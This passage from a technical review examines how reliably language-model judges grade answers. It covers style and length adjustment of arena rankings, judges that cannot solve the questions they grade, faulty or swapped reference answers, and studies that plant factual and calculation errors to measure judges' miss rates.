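The largest recent test found little benefit from prompting judge models separately for each criterion. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Trained annotators chose the better answer, or declared a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They spent about 12 minutes on each pair and checked facts when necessary. Twelve judge models from 2024 and 2025 then did the same comparisons, either in one call for all five criteria or in a separate call for each.

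Mikhailov and colleagues scored the judges' agreement with people by macro-F1, which averages F1 over the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie). Separate calls lowered this score by an average of 0.2 points compared with joint ones. When the judges also had to write a reason before each verdict, separate calls scored 3.0 points lower than joint ones, with the largest drop, 4.6 points, on truthfulness. Readers who saw only a judge's reasons for a wrong verdict could recover that verdict 87% of the time, so the reasons usually supported the wrong verdict coherently.

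These results don't directly contradict Wu and Aji's. *PRIMEAPE* uses one annotator's preference, reviewed by a second person, as its standard, whereas Wu and Aji knew which answers contained planted errors. The annotators also saw no difference in truthfulness in 72.4% of the pairs, so many comparisons gave a judge no factual error to find. A judge could get better at catching planted errors and gain very little on this measure. But the results mean that separate prompts are not a general solution, and anyone who uses them should test them on answers with known errors.

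Evidence on the halo effect is mixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges one criterion at a time by default to avoid it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the effect in essay marking and found no credible evidence that models are more prone to it than trained human markers, but the result depended on how the ratings were calibrated, and the question remains open. If people have the same problem, it is worth trying separate questions for each criterion with both human and model graders.

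According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), lists of criteria improve judges' accuracy on standard samples but reduce it on adversarial ones. A judge using a list focuses on the listed qualities and can ignore the rest. Fluent wrong answers may resemble the adversarial samples more closely, since their visible qualities are good.

The wording of the prompt affects which mistakes a judge makes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 question-and-answer pairs as right or wrong. Detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed their accuracy. The judges apparently accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected more correct ones, which may be a good tradeoff when the model being judged gives many wrong answers.

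### Adjusting for length and style

Instead of changing the question, researchers can remove the influence of style from the votes afterwards. In August 2024 LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced this method on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS then ran. The usual ranking estimates a strength β for each model from its wins and losses. The adjusted version adds the differences in style between the two answers:

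P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

Here σ turns any number into a probability. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each γ measures how strongly that feature affects the votes. If voters favour long answers, the length term accounts for part of a wordy model's success, and the model's β falls. On Arena, as the site is now called, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models after the adjustment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later adjusted for emoji and emotional tone as well.

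Adjusting for length and formatting does little to expose a factual error that barely changes either. "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" and the same sentence with Dar es Salaam are nearly the same length, and neither has any formatting. In Wu and Aji's data, adjusting for length could help short correct answers against long flawed ones, but it would not widen the crowd's narrow 66-point gap between correct answers and those with major errors.

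Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested whether adjusted rankings track ability better. They analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, the French government's version of Chatbot Arena. After they accounted for length, other formatting and vocabulary, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. An answer that was one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds. The full adjustment moved 36 models by at least ten places.

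The adjusted ranking was no closer to independent tests of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 with the ranking adjusted for formatting and 0.64 with the fully adjusted ranking. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks that shared enough models with the ranking, though none of the differences was statistically clear. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that stronger models may also write longer and better organised answers, in which case the adjustment removes real quality along with the bias. They recommend publishing both rankings.

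Adjusting ratings for answer length may not remove the link between the two. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a comparison of ten models with 795 votes, the correlation between a model's typical answer length and its rating was 0.78 before the adjustment and 0.72 after it.

Model judges tend to favour longer answers more than people do. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, 10 of the 12 judges chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did for the same pairs. For overall quality, the difference was close to zero when the answers had similar lengths and 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this preference varies by model family, so a correction that works for one judge may not work for another.

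A judge can be free of style bias and still miss factual errors, as a judge that gives every answer the same score would. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which studies judges of research ideas, therefore measures three things together: how much a score changes when only the style changes, how often the judge recognises flawed substance, and whether style or substance affects the score more when they conflict. Wu and Aji's comparison of long flawed answers with short correct ones was an early test of the third.

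## Judges that cannot answer the question themselves

Without a reference answer, a model judge has to rely on its own knowledge and working to tell right answers from wrong ones, even if it ignores length and style. A judge that can solve a problem doesn't always use that ability when it grades. In 2023, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to arithmetic problems that it solved correctly when it saw only the question.

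### Wrong sums in MT-Bench

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues published alongside Chatbot Arena, has 80 test questions, each with a follow-up, spread evenly over eight categories that include mathematics and reasoning. In one mathematics question, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One model answered $115 and another $295. GPT-4 answered $280 when given only the question. As the judge, it correctly worked out the subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct.

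A language model generates each word based on all the text before it, and for a judge that text includes the answers under review. With $295 already in that text, GPT-4 was more likely to end its own calculation with $295. GPT-4 made a similar error when judging two models' answers to a reasoning question in which oranges cost more than apples but less than bananas. Both of those models denied that bananas must then cost the most. GPT-4 rated both answers accurate and preferred the more concise one, although it solved the puzzle correctly on its own.

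Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions. For each question, GPT-4 compared an answer from LLaMA-13B with one from Vicuna-13B in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 marked an incorrect answer as correct.

| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Plain | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem step by step, then grade | 6 of 20 |
| Grade with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

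The step-by-step prompt instructed GPT-4 to solve the problem independently before comparing the two models' answers. But the prompt also contained those answers, and GPT-4 often repeated a mistake from one of them. One question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. There are 19, from −14 to 4. One model answered 19 without showing any work. The other correctly derived that x lies between −15 and 5 but miscounted the integers as 20. GPT-4 reproduced this derivation almost word for word, including the miscount, and marked the correct answer wrong.

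GPT-4 wrote the reference answers in this test, solving each problem in a separate call before it had seen either model's answer. The judging prompt then included its solution as the reference. The drop from 14 failures to 3 therefore came from preventing the answers under review from influencing GPT-4's own solution. With only twenty verdicts on ten questions, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance, but the drop from 14 to 3 is less likely to be.

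Swapping the order of the two answers, a common check on judges, would not have exposed these failures. The verdict stayed the same for 86% of mathematics questions but only 36% of humanities questions, so a team that used consistency as a sign of quality would have trusted the mathematics verdicts most.

### Faulty references

A judge's own solution is a good reference only if it is right. MT-Bench uses GPT-4's answers as references for its mathematics and reasoning questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked all 40 of these references, including those for follow-up questions, and found that 15 were either wrong or reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning.

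One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula gives

area = ½ × |0 × (1 − 3) + (−1) × (3 − 0) + 3 × (0 − 1)| = ½ × |0 − 3 − 3| = 3.

GPT-4's reference has 3 in place of the first −3, so the terms cancel and the area comes out as 0. The reference then includes a false explanation that the three points lie on one line and form no triangle. A judge that follows this reference will reject the correct answer and accept an answer with the same error.

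### Two hundred questions graded by experts

After correcting the 40 references by hand, Krumdick and colleagues used them in a larger test of whether judges need to know the answer. They added 160 business and finance questions, in 80 two-part conversations. Financial analysts wrote the questions and reference answers, and each pair took about an hour to write and check.

A typical question concerns a company that leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. The question asks how the lease affects the accounts for 2023. The total of $21,000 comes to $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months that fall in 2023. Since the company has paid only $3,000, it must record another $4,875 as owed. Like the problem about the journey that starts at 9:40, this one needs only simple arithmetic, but a model also has to know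 the accounting rule. Many readers would find it reasonable to enter just the $3,000 payment.

Six models answered all 200 questions, which produced 1,200 answers. Three people marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not sure. They had the reference in front of them and could look things up, but they could not use chatbots. If any part of an answer was wrong, they had to mark the whole answer wrong. The percentages below are the answers that they judged correct:

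| Model | MT-Bench | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 77.5% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.5% | 46.3% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 65.0% | 36.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.0% | 35.0% |

Grading was hard even for people who had the reference answer. All three graders gave the same verdict of correct or incorrect for only 54% of the answers. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% for which the graders reached no consensus or a consensus of "not sure".

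Five of the models then served as judges. Gemma 2 2B could not, because it did not reliably produce a verdict in the required format. Each judge reasoned step by step, graded every answer five times and took the majority verdict. The judges graded under three conditions: with no reference, with their own answer to the question as the reference, and with the human reference.

The judges' success at answering each question was already known from the first part of the study. This made it possible to calculate Cohen's kappa between judge and experts separately for the questions that a judge had answered correctly and those that it had not. In the next table, the first number in each cell is for questions the judge could answer, and the second is for questions it couldn't. The judges graded one answer at a time:

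| Judge | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.16 | 0.52 / 0.13 | 0.59 / 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.02 | 0.67 / 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 / 0.08 | 0.37 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.43 / 0.65 |

The judges also compared pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, in both orders:

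| Judge | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 / −0.08 | 0.88 / −0.08 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it had got wrong than on those it had got right. When judges graded single answers to the questions they had got wrong, kappa was between 0.03 and 0.18, which is close to chance. The remedy from MT-Bench is to give the judge its own answer as a reference. In pairwise comparisons, this always helped on questions the judge had got right but never on the others, where it cut GPT-4o's kappa from 0.30 to 0.16. With a human reference, agreement on the questions the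 judges had got wrong rose to between 0.56 and 0.92.

Questions that one model fails are usually harder for the others too, so the gap between the two groups could partly reflect difficulty. The effect of the human reference is better evidence, because adding it restored most of the agreement on the same answers. If those answers had just been too complicated to grade, a reference wouldn't have helped so much.

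GPT-4o's kappa of 0.81 on questions it had failed is oddly higher than its 0.59 on those it had answered correctly. Kappa is sensitive to the mix of right and wrong answers, and on questions that GPT-4o can answer, most of the other models' answers are probably right too. With a human reference, its F1 scores for the two groups are almost equal, at 0.86 and 0.84, while without a reference its F1 score on the questions it had failed was 0.34. It is therefore safer to compare the three conditions for the same group of questions than to compare the two numbers in a cell.

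Across all the single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference had a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without a reference and 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own answer. The human reference allowed a judge small enough to run on a consumer graphics card to grade better than one of the strongest models of 2024. A second version of the prompt produced nearly the same result.

The comparison somewhat favours the human reference. The experts had the same reference as the judge and had to treat it as correct when grading, so a mistake in it could mislead both without reducing their agreement. In one published finance example, the reference gives $183,160,000 divided by $550,750,000 as 33.24% instead of 33.26%, but the error is harmless because both round to 33%.

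A reference's correctness matters more than whether a person wrote it. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had a kappa of 0.69 when given human references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers, which experts had checked, compared with 0.46 without a reference. A reference from an unrelated question did no harm (0.50), but one that people had subtly altered to be wrong lowered kappa to 0.21, and judges rejected many correct answers. The 15 faulty references in MT-Bench may therefore have been worse than none, and checking a model's draft answers is a reasonable way to save some of the hour that each finance question took.

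### The same weakness in other languages and subjects

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. They first measured what each judge knew about the task, then whether its verdicts changed when they added a reference answer or moved it within the prompt. Without a reference, the judges gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts, depending on the setting, and a comparison with human annotations showed that the changes were generally for the better.

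Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample of answers both with and without reference answers before relying on a judge that has no references. If the verdicts change a lot when the references are added, the judge probably doesn't know the subject well enough. Someone still has to write references for the sample, but not for the entire test.

A reference is not the only useful form of help. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a 2026 study of what judges need to be shown, a judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 with neither a reference nor background knowledge, 0.852 with background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference. Part of the reference's advantage was mechanical, because a correct answer largely repeats it. (Where many different answers would be acceptable, as with summaries, a single reference can do harm.)

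An earlier paper, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), reports that models that had failed a question could still judge other answers to it accurately once they were given the reference answer.

### Why shared mistakes pass

Suppose a judge without a reference reads an answer that incorrectly names Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. If the judge learned the same association in training, the answer matches what it would have written, so nothing prompts it to object. Asking for an explanation may only produce a confident defense of the error. If the judge first writes its own reference, the reference will contain the same error, and a correct answer will look wrong.

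A judge can also make a different mistake from the one in the answer. On the lease question, the answer might put the expense at $3,000 while the judge calculates $10,500. The judge then rejects the wrong answer only because it doesn't match the judge's own wrong figure, and it would reject the correct $7,875 as well. This helps explain why kappa can be close to zero even when the judge rejects some answers.

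Krumdick and colleagues found that the judges accepted their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference answer or used one it had written itself, and smaller when it had a human-written one. This leniency also contributes to the low kappas above, because on every question a judge had failed, one of the six answers it graded was its own wrong answer.

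Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using a different model as the judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 92 wrong verdicts that one specialised judge gave on a set of health questions. Three general language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if errors were independent.

A judge that can't tell whether an answer is right tends to score it highly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts, and the scores clustered near the top of the scale because most answers look good when read alone. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges, and roughly 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were false passes, meaning wrong answers marked as correct. That share depends on how many of the answers were wrong, so it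 doesn't give the false-pass rate.

Shared difficulties also mean that a judge's test score overstates how many errors it can catch. Take 100 questions of which the judge can answer 70, and a model that gets 40 of the 100 wrong. Assume that the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers when it knows the right one and 70% when it doesn't. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, the judge would know the answer to 28 of the 40 questions, and would accept

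28 × 0.10 + 12 × 0.70 = 11.2 wrong answers, or 28%.

In practice, hard questions tend to be hard for both. If 25 of the model's 40 errors are on questions that the judge can't answer either, the judge accepts

15 × 0.10 + 25 × 0.70 = 19 wrong answers, or 47.5%.

The judge answers 70% of the questions correctly in both cases, but in the second case it correctly answers only 15 of the 40 questions where the answer it is grading contains an error.

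### Judges that overrule the reference

A reference answer helps a judge only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by giving judges deliberately false references. They took questions from four sets, including Natural Questions and SciQ (science questions), and replaced each reference with the answer to another question. In one version, the replacement had to be the same type of answer, such as one person for another. They also wrote one full-sentence answer to match the original reference and one to match the replacement.

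The judges had to say whether an answer agreed with the reference they were given. The original answer was correct only with the original reference, and the swapped answer only with the swapped reference. These are the accuracies of five of the 13 judges for replacements of the same type, first with the original reference and then with the swapped one. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

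| Judge | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5% / 59.3% | 98.5% / 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 98.2% / 74.5% | 99.1% / 54.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.5% / 69.7% | 98.6% / 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 98.7% / 91.5% | 99.0% / 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% / 95.7% | 97.6% / 95.3% |

GPT-4o failed mainly by rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference, accepting only 26.8% of them on Natural Questions. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the answer named Bing Russell, an American actor. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect, reasoning that the reference was wrong and the enemy was Shere Khan.

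Lee and colleagues attribute this to the judges' own knowledge. Judges were less likely to follow a swapped reference when the replacement name was famous, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was obscure, and more likely to follow one for facts that change quickly. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy on Natural Questions from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason step by step often increased the loss, from 48.7 to 66.2 points on SciQ, because GPT-4o used the extra text to argue from its own knowledge. Step-by-step reasoning helped on one of the four sets, when the replacement was of the same type.

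These results seem to contradict those of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges made good use of references on questions they had answered incorrectly. The difference probably lies in how strongly the judge favors its own answer. A model that miscalculates a lease expense has no strong prior for its figure, and the expert's reference shows working that the model can follow. The reference "Bing Russell" gives only a name, without any explanation, and contradicts something that appeared many times in the model's training data.

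Another test by Lee and colleagues suggests that ordinary disagreements are less of a problem. They picked out questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The judges were about as accurate with a reference that contradicted their answer as with one that repeated it. Some of these disagreements were slight. For example, when asked for a word for the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the reference was "separationism". The risk is greatest with popular misconceptions, where a judge may be confidently wrong. A judge that strongly associates Tanzania with Dar es Salaam might reject "Dodoma" as the capital even when given the correct reference.

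A judge is sometimes right to overrule its reference. Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o a deliberately wrong reference that mixed up annuities, which pay a regular income, with American individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o pointed out the confusion and marked a correct answer as correct. The same behaviour would have helped with MT-Bench's faulty triangle. But a verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge corrected the reference or made a mistake itself. Krumdick and colleagues' human graders had to note any errors in the reference but grade as if it were right. Model judges could follow the same rule, with a person checking the cases they flag.

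### Stronger judges and harder questions

A stronger judge can answer more questions, so the problem shrinks on a fixed test. A judge that could answer 95 of the 100 questions in the example would accept at most 5 × 0.70 + 35 × 0.10 = 7 of the 40 wrong answers. The judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study, including GPT-4o, date from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 could probably answer most of the finance questions. Their verdicts would still need checking, because GPT-4o's verdicts on single answers had a kappa of only 0.46 without a reference, even on questions it could answer.

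Stronger models need harder tests, though, and these again include questions the judge can't answer. *JudgeBench* (October 2024) compared judges on difficult questions. One judge, GPT-4o, was prompted to write its own reference answer first, and it picked the right answer in 56.57% of the pairs, not much better than guessing. GPT-4o was a later model than the GPT-4 judge in the MT-Bench test and used a similar remedy, but the questions were harder.

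Larger models aren't necessarily better at following a reference either. Qwen-3-30B lost more accuracy from swapped references than Qwen-3-4B did. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem, but GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B did much better in their tests. Training a model to reason seems to help, although asking GPT-4o to reason did not.

A much stronger judge has an advantage when evaluating a small language model, because it can answer many of the questions the small model gets wrong. Gemma 2 2B failed 104 of the 160 finance questions and GPT-4o failed 51, so GPT-4o correctly answered at least 53 (104 − 51) of the questions that Gemma failed. Today's best models should be able to answer considerably more of them.

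A small model that grades other models on a local computer has no such advantage. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as judges on 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon ones. Without the answer key, neither could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. With the key, Qwen3-14B still accepted 10.3% of the incorrect answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 17.0%. Because only 20.4% of the answers were correct, even these error rates inflated the measured accuracy, to 25.2% with Qwen3-14B as judge and 32.5% with Qwen3-8B.

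## Altered numbers and calculations that model judges overlook

Judges grade poorly when they can't answer the question themselves, but they also miss mistakes in work they could easily check. In June 2024 Doddapaneni and colleagues measured how often this happens by planting errors in good answers and sorting them by kind. Their judges, including GPT-4-Turbo, are now old, but the results are still useful because the study graded the same altered answers in three ways.

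### Planting the errors

Doddapaneni and colleagues built the test from 500 prompts. They wrote some themselves and took others from existing test sets such as MT-Bench and the mathematics collections GSM8K and MATH. GPT-4-Turbo answered the prompts and then produced altered versions of its answers, each with one kind of error. Seventeen graduate students compared the altered answers with the originals and accepted an alteration as an error only if the altered answer deserved a lower score. This produced 2,400 altered answers, of which 1,884 had errors of 22 kinds and 516 had harmless changes.

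Eleven of the 22 kinds concern facts or reasoning, and the rest concern writing quality and following instructions. In the journey that starts at 9:40, for example, a calculation error would be a wrong sum along the way. A miscopied number would turn the 35-minute wait into 53 minutes. With a wrong final result, the work would correctly total 5 h 10 min, but the answer given would be 4 h 50 min. A wrong unit would give the total as 310 hours instead of 310 minutes.

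### What counted as a miss

The definition of a miss depended on the form of grading:

- **One answer alone.** The judge scored the original and the altered answer separately. It missed the error if the altered answer's score was no lower. Any reduction counted as a catch.
- **Two answers side by side.** The judge compared the original with the altered answer twice, once in each order. It missed the error unless it chose the original both times. A judge that picked an answer at random each time would miss 75% of the errors.
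- **With a reference.** The original answer served as the reference. The judge missed the error only if it gave the altered answer full marks, so 9 out of 10 counted as a catch.

These are GPT-4-Turbo's miss rates for the most relevant kinds of error. When it graded one answer at a time, it had to explain its score. The side-by-side column uses the prompt with which it missed the fewest factual errors. That prompt gave it detailed rules and told it what to look for, such as fabricated content.

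| Planted error | Answers | Alone | Side by side | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figure (1987 → 1887) | 74 | 59% | 40% | 8% |
| Swapped name (Poland → London) | 87 | 51% | 28% | 9% |
| Missing fact | 69 | 64% | 87% | 52% |
| **All factual errors** | 483 | 54% | 42% | 11% |
| Calculation error (2 + 3 = 6) | 149 | 23% | 27% | 4% |
| Miscopied number | 83 | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Wrong final result after correct work | 97 | 44% | 34% | 1% |
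| Wrong unit | 77 | 21% | 48% | 13% |
| Wrong formula (πr² → 2πr) | 88 | 22% | 33% | 1% |
| **All reasoning errors** | 494 | 25% | 32% | 4% |

When GPT-4-Turbo graded answers alone, it missed factual errors about twice as often as reasoning errors. Most of the reasoning problems, like the question about the journey, can be checked without outside facts. But the judge still missed 44% of the wrong final results, even though it only had to compare the last line with the working above it. Leniency towards sound working doesn't fully explain these misses, since taking off a single point would have counted as a catch.

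*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) separates two versions of this kind of error. One changes only the final answer, and the other changes the same value throughout the working, so that everything agrees with the wrong result. The fluent wrong answer about the journey is closer to the second, since its arrival time is consistent with its wrong total.

In side-by-side comparisons, GPT-4-Turbo often failed to pick the right answer reliably, but it almost never firmly preferred the wrong one, which makes its misses look less serious. Of 476 pairs with a factual error, it consistently preferred the altered answer in only two. It called the answers equally good in 68 and changed its verdict when their order changed in 128.

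Other judges did worse when grading each answer on its own. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 73% of factual and 41% of reasoning errors, and Claude 3 Opus missed 84% and 47%. Llama-3-70B missed 87% and 65%, calculated from the published counts. The published percentages for Llama-3-70B, 95% and 71%, are too high, apparently because the counts were divided by too small a total. The same table gives it miss rates above 100% for several kinds of error.

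### Rubrics and explanations

Giving GPT-4-Turbo a rubric, or scoring guide, seemed to make it worse at grading answers on their own. It missed 73% of factual errors with the rubric, up from 54% without it, and 33% of reasoning errors, up from 25%. Doddapaneni and colleagues suggest that extra criteria may make a judge more thorough without helping it detect subtle errors.

The results for harmless changes suggest a different explanation, that some of the reductions counted as catches without a rubric were probably noise. GPT-4-Turbo left the score alone for only 71% of harmless changes without a rubric, compared with 96% with one. If the remaining changes in score were all reductions, it marked down 46% of factual errors and 29% of harmless changes without a rubric, compared with 27% and 4% with one. The gap between factual errors and harmless changes is then 17 points without a rubric and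 23 with one. For reasoning errors, the gap is 46 points without a rubric and 63 with one.

I think the rubric mainly made the judge less willing to change a score. The rubric prompts' 1 to 3 scale probably contributed, because one wrong date may not seem worth a third of the marks. With a scale from 1 to 5, the judge missed slightly fewer errors.

The judge's explanations support this reading. Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo read the explanations for altered answers that had lost no marks and look for any reported mistake. With the plain prompt, it found one in 21 of the 260 missed factual errors. When the prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to look for fabricated content, it lowered fewer scores, but its explanations reported a mistake in 111 of 356 misses. Counting those as catches, the two prompts missed almost the same share of factual errors, 50% and 51%. (The reported mistake may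 not always have been the planted one.)

Newer judges also identify errors without penalising them enough. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares model judges with experts on students' mathematics, describes two cases in which the judge identified the student's key error but still scored the work too high. A scoring formula can also let a detected error through. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests a system that combines several checks on answers drawn from databases into one score. The judge flagged 58 answers with a planted error in how the data were totalled or averaged, but 11 of them still passed because the other checks kept the score high enough.

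A team checking whether an answer is false should therefore ask the judge for a list of errors as well as a score. If the score must reflect accuracy, the instructions should also state how much a false statement lowers it.

### When the reference is the original text

GPT-4-Turbo's miss rates of 11% and 4% with a reference would probably be higher in ordinary grading. GPT-4-Turbo had made the wrong answers by altering the references, so an answer and its reference could be identical except for one name or number. A judge could find the error by looking for the difference, without understanding either text. In ordinary grading, the answer and the reference have different authors and share little wording.

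The harmless changes alter the wording but not the facts. The last column below gives the balanced accuracy, with the harmless changes counted as the correct answers. It is approximate because these changes come from all four areas of the test.

| Judge with reference | Factual errors given full marks | Harmless changes given full marks | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 11% | 63% | 0.76 |
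| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 33% | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1% | 13% | 0.56 |
| Prometheus 2 | 62% | 38% | 0.38 |

Llama-3-70B missed the fewest errors because it gave almost no answers full marks. By this measure, it was barely better than chance. Prometheus 2, an open model trained specifically as a judge, gave full marks more often to answers with factual errors than to answers with harmless changes. This could be because the answers with errors were more similar to the reference, since swapping one name changes a text much less than paraphrasing all of it.

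The full-marks rule also leaves out some lenient grading. GPT-4-Turbo gave 9 out of 10 to another 108 of the 483 answers with factual errors. If a score of 9 counted as a pass, its miss rate would be 33% instead of 11%, and for altered figures it would be 36% instead of 8%. On a leaderboard that averages scores, losing one point for a false date would have little effect.

### False information in Korean answers

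The planted errors may also have been easier or harder to notice than they seemed to the students who checked them. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, controlled for this by keeping only errors that people could find. An annotator inserted false information into Korean answers that human raters had scored highly, and three reviewers looked at each altered passage. Son and colleagues discarded the answers in which the reviewers couldn't identify the error, which left 54.

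The researchers then read the judges' written feedback and counted how often it named the planted error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each named 9 of the 54 errors when grading each answer on its own. Of the 34 errors that changed only individual words, GPT-4o named one and Claude named none. Of the seven that changed a whole paragraph, GPT-4o named four and Claude named six. Replacing Dodoma with Dar es Salaam in an answer would be a word-level error, the kind the judges almost always missed.

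The judges named many more errors when they saw the original next to the altered answer. GPT-4o named 26 and Claude 32. But a correct choice is weak evidence that the judge found the error. GPT-4o chose the original in 36 pairs, so at least ten of its correct choices weren't based on the actual error. It also invented a reason for preferring one answer in 13 cases, and Claude did so in 16.

The judges worked in Korean on questions that often involved Korean culture, so these rates may not apply to English. Son and colleagues did not plant errors in English answers, but they tested judges in both languages on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to science and mathematics questions. Llama-3.1-405B picked the correct solution to the easier questions in 83% of the English pairs and 71% of the Korean ones, and to the harder questions in 65% and 54%. The smaller Llama-3.1-70B did better in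 Korean on the harder questions, but there were only 99 pairs in each language, so small differences mean little.

### Scientific errors side by side

Comparing answers doesn't always help. For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) collected 1,001 answers from a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit and had a language model make each one wrong by reversing a statement or replacing a term. For example, an altered answer might say that RNA rather than DNA is copied when cells divide. Human annotators kept only answers that were coherent, relevant and false.

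In one task, the judges saw a single answer and decided whether it was entirely correct. In the other, they saw the original and the altered answer and picked the correct one. GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.67 for single answers and 0.53 for pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing answers is harder than judging them independently.

The fall in F1 probably overstates the difference between judging single answers and judging pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by less, from 67% to 60%, where guessing would give 50% in both tasks. A judge that called every answer wrong would also get an F1 of 0.67 for single answers if half of them were wrong. The F1 scores for the two tasks may not measure the same thing, since Gemma-3-12B's F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.48 while its accuracy rose from 65% to 71%. Six of the nine models were less accurate on pairs, and three were more accurate.

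Position bias may explain part of GPT-4o's result. Its precision for pairs was 0.73 and its recall 0.59, which look like averages over the two positions. A judge that usually picks the answer in the same position would produce similar figures. Under the stricter rule of Doddapaneni and colleagues, many of that judge's correct choices would count as misses because they would change when the order of the answers was reversed.

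Model judges probably also miss errors because they lack the relevant knowledge. When GPT-4o was asked to find the error in an altered answer, it found the reversed sentence 66% of the time and the replaced term 47% of the time. When Wang and colleagues marked the replaced term, GPT-4o supplied the correct one only 28% of the time.

Small models were close to guessing on single answers. Llama-3.2-3B was right 52% of the time and Gemma-3-4B 58%. When the open models pointed to the wrong term, 61% of their choices were unrelated to the actual error. Their wrong choices were often technical terms or scientific-sounding phrases. The largest open model, with 70 billion parameters, failed this way only slightly less often.

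### Judges released in 2026

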